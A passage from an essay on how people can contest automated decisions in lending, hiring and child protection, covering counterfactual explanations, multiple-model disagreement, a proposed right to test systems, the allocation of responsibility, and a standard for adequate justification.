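| Someone similar to Ben | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |

Ana and Ben can both complain that the model approved someone almost identical to them. Ana's refusal was right and Ben's was wrong, but neither can tell from the counterfactual whether their own refusal was right.

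LIME does no better. Its explanation for Ben would be that longer employment lowers his score, the opposite of what he would expect. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying, whom the model puts at 80% and rightly approves, would get exactly the same explanation. An odd LIME result therefore shows that some nearby estimates are wrong, but not that any decision is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues extend the argument to Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. In the toy loan example, "low income and high debts" is an anchor. An applicant might object that anyone with a reliable guarantor should get a loan, whatever their debts. The proof again shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby, but this result is less damaging than it looks, because the competing reason does not cover the person in the paper's counterexample. If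 the reason does cover the applicant and is sufficient, her refusal was unwarranted. However, it is difficult to establish that the reason meets these conditions, and the anchor does not help.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

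That is a good reason to review the case, but it does not prove that refusing her was a mistake, since most of the models give the same result. In the earlier example of two equally accurate rules, one based on income and one on debt, our applicant could not use this argument because she failed both. A neighbour with a low income and low debts could use it if the lender refused him under the income rule.

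A challenge is stronger when it is based on wrong data. If our applicant can prove that her debts are low, the lender's own table gives her 60 points, and the lender can reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. She needs to see what the lender recorded and find out what score the model gives with the corrected entry. Some errors will make no difference. For example, if the lender overstated her debts but the true figure still counts as high, her score stays at 20.

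The remaining kind is evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by a program might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. Suppose our applicant's brother offers to guarantee her loan, and 70% of low earners with high debts and a guarantor repay. Her income and debts alone warrant a refusal, but adding the guarantee warrants approval. A lender that has never recorded guarantors will not have the 70% figure, so she would have to persuade a member of staff that the guarantee is enough to justify approving the loan.

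In support, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender with perfect estimates makes no more wrong decisions on average when it uses more information. This holds for the toy lender's threshold of one half. With other thresholds, extra information can increase the number of mistakes, but it still reduces the total harm they do if the threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is.

Supplying all this evidence would be expensive, because lenders would have to train extra models, answer queries and read whatever applicants sent in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest is empty without this evidence, and that an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges may be wrong to automate the decision.

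### What explanations can still contribute

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, but they set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They require only evidence that should trigger a review, not evidence that should overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant whom the model refused for asking for too little has good grounds to contest the refusal, even though it may turn out to be warranted.

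An explanation can also show someone which evidence to look for. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can cause fatigue, so the model's pattern is generally sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can tell from the counterfactual that his diagnosis is the neglected evidence he should present, although the counterfactual does not prove the model wrong.

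He can make that connection only because he knows some medicine. In a real case, employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. It would have helped Behm to be told that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness had affected the result and did not matter for the work. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose questions and interpret the answers.

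Many counterfactuals can also be true of the same decision, and the organisation chooses which to disclose. If Birch's program made an exception for people in the east with very high incomes, Birch could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning her postcode. Full disclosure would be laborious because changes have to be checked in combination as well as one at a time. A program might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Ruling out discrimination on ten yes-or-no characteristics would mean checking 1,023 combinations of changes.

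Some philosophers think people have a moral right to explanations despite these difficulties. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, and it covers recourse as well as contestation. Vredenburgh argues that protecting it requires explaining both the causes of a decision and the reasons for the rules, with a tolerable burden. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Other critics, whom Huang and Grote discuss, object that explanations are expensive and that few lay people can use them.

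The evidence about explanation methods supports the critics on the last point, but it does not undermine the interest Vredenburgh describes. If people need to be able to argue their own case, they have a claim to whatever makes that possible. For our applicant, a copy of her record and a chance to mention the guarantor may be more useful than a list of Shapley values.

### A right to test the system

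Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's weights. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71.

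This would entitle Maria to an appeal, at which the employer would have to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, or more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold, or if three or more changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. Stewart treats these numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust.

A changed result can prove different things, depending on what the person altered. If our applicant replaces a wrong debt figure with the right one and gets 60 points, her refusal was unwarranted. If an applicant to Birch changes only her postcode and gets the loan, she has strong evidence of discrimination. But if our applicant enters a higher income than she has and is approved, she learns only about recourse.

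Huang and Grote, who make a similar proposal, warn that outsiders can use repeated queries to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. Four queries would fully reveal the toy lender's model. A limit of 50 protects a larger model better, because with thirty yes-or-no features, 50 queries cover only about one in 21 million possible combinations. The same limit makes it easy to miss a fault, so Stewart suggests making 10 to 15 of the queries standard tests for legally protected characteristics.

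Companies could also cheat by making the model behave better during tests, as carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart's remedies include unannounced audits and logs that show whether the system treats test queries differently. People who know how to use the tests, or can pay someone who does, would benefit most unless the state funded help for others.

Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. He bases this partly on American credit bureaus, which handle about eight million disputes a year at $5 to $10 each, or $40 million to $80 million in total. Investigating why a model responds to a graduation year could easily cost more than correcting a credit record.

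### Who holds the evidence and who gets the blame

The organisation that must answer a challenge may be unable to run such a test. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes automated decisions as chains of models, data, software and human choices that several companies control. A lender's logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they often omit other things needed for a re-run, such as the model version and the thresholds. If the supplier has updated the model since a loan was refused, the refusal may be impossible to reconstruct.

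The applicant has no contract with the supplier, so the lender should solve this problem. It can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier agrees to keep old versions and hand over evidence. Stewart would require such contract terms and let a court or regulator hold missing evidence against the organisation that should have kept it. Without these rules, a lender could weaken every challenge by outsourcing the decision.

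Explanations might even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that people blame someone for acting on bad reasons, so they may also blame a program that appears to give reasons. Counterfactuals may also suggest that the people affected had control over the result. If a letter tells our applicant that lower debts would have got her the loan, the refusal can seem her own fault. Staff who use a system may also be blamed for its designers' choices. Lima and colleagues fear that companies could exploit these effects.

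Lima and colleagues base their argument on earlier research on blame and on philosophical theories, and they did not test whether explanations shift blame in practice. Whether an explanation does so probably depends largely on its wording. For example, "We refuse applicants who score below 50, and we gave you 20 because of your income and debts" makes it clear who decided. Lima and colleagues would keep explanations, but they also want the law to fix in advance what designers and users must answer for, and organisations to keep records from the first decision to commission a system.

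Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* is concerned with power as well as blame. She imagines a child protection program that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The advice would help parents get what they want, but it would also give the state power over their private lives, and they could not question whether it made sense. Publishing technical details instead would leave citizens dependent on experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its program for screening reports of child mistreatment, but researchers still disagree about whether it is biased, and Pamuk argues that officials have never publicly justified the value judgements behind it.

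She wants governments to justify the whole system by explaining what it is for, what it optimises and who gains or loses. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used a formula to predict grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. A counterfactual explanation might have been that they would have got higher grades if they had worked harder. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and preserve each school's past results, which let the public trace the unfairness to particular choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

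Pamuk concedes that accurate counterfactuals help individuals and that transparency is better than secrecy. Dependence on experts is also less worrying if some of them work for the people affected, as Huang and Grote's case workers would. A public debate about the purpose of lending would not reveal that the lender had recorded our applicant's debts wrongly, so she needs a way to challenge the decision about her as well as a justification of the system.

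### A standard for adequate justification

The following standard combines arguments from these works, none of which sets out a complete test of whether an automated decision is adequately justified. No court or regulator has adopted this standard.

| Requirement | What the toy lender would provide | Who must see it |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate aim | Why it wants at least half of each group to repay, and why it offers no smaller loan | The applicant, the regulator and the public |
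| Correct data | Her income and debts as recorded | The applicant |
| Evidence that the rule serves the aim for people like her | How many similar borrowers it has had, and how many repaid | An independent auditor or the regulator, with a summary for her |
| A record that the lender in fact applied the rule | The inputs, model version, score, threshold and any human changes | An auditor or court, with the main entries for her |
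| A real route to reversal | A person with the authority and time to change the decision | The applicant |

A decision can meet most of these requirements and still be unjustified. Birch could cite a legitimate aim, correct data and good evidence that low earners with high debts seldom repay, but an accurate record would show that it had applied a different rule. A way to get the decision reversed matters because evidence is useless if nobody has to act on it. In six of the 168 legal cases that Stewart collected, people suing online platforms had been able to examine the algorithm in detail. They lost all six because American law shields platforms from such claims.

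People can check the aim, the data and the route to reversal without understanding the model. Humans choose the aim and the route, and the applicant can check the data on her debts because she knows what she owes. An auditor can usually check the record by re-running the model, and can look for a hidden rule by changing the postcode and seeing whether the result changes. But this finds only the hidden rules that the auditor thinks to test for, so the auditor may need to look inside the model when there is reason to suspect others.

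Outcomes alone can provide the evidence about similar people if the lender has enough of those outcomes. If 20 of 100 similar borrowers repaid, the true rate is very probably well below the threshold. If only one of five repaid, the share is still 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The lender would then need other grounds for refusing, such as an explanation of why these debts make repayment unlikely. It would also have to defend its choice of comparison group, because she is similar to different people in different ways.

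A lender has to justify its aim and collect its evidence only once for each version of the system, so it can spread the cost over thousands of decisions. Only the data, the record and any appeal are specific to each applicant. This is a reply to the objection that human loan officers seldom meet such a standard.

### How much to demand

The full standard would be excessive for a film recommendation, because a bad one wastes an evening at most and viewers can soon judge it for themselves. Stewart would vary the right to test with the stakes, giving full access for decisions about credit, jobs, housing, health care and criminal justice, but only overall statistics for recommendations and advertising. The standard should also depend on how easily people can check the result themselves.

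Suppose two systems each make a mistake in 10% of cases. If the people affected can recognise nine in ten of the first system's mistakes and get them reversed, 1% of all cases end in an uncorrected mistake. If they can recognise only one in ten of the second system's mistakes, 9% do. The expected harm that remains is

error rate × share of errors that nobody corrects × harm per error

The harder it is for people to check an automated decision and get it changed, the more evidence an organisation should have to produce before it uses the system, and the fuller the records it should have to keep afterwards. A tax office that sends someone a worked calculation needs to say little about the software that produced it, even if the bill is large, because the person can check the calculation and get mistakes corrected.

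Being able to check one part of a decision reduces the demand only for that part. Our applicant can confirm that her score of 20 is below 50, but she cannot tell from this whether 50 is a reasonable threshold. The formula also omits wrongs that do not depend on the outcome, such as Birch's discrimination, so a lender should have to keep a record of the rule it applied even for small loans.

The demand for justification is greatest when a mistake would be disastrous and hardly anyone could recognise it. If a court takes a child away because a program predicts harm, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. In Allegheny County, staff combine a program's score with their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. A visit can produce evidence about that particular family, which the parents can see and dispute.
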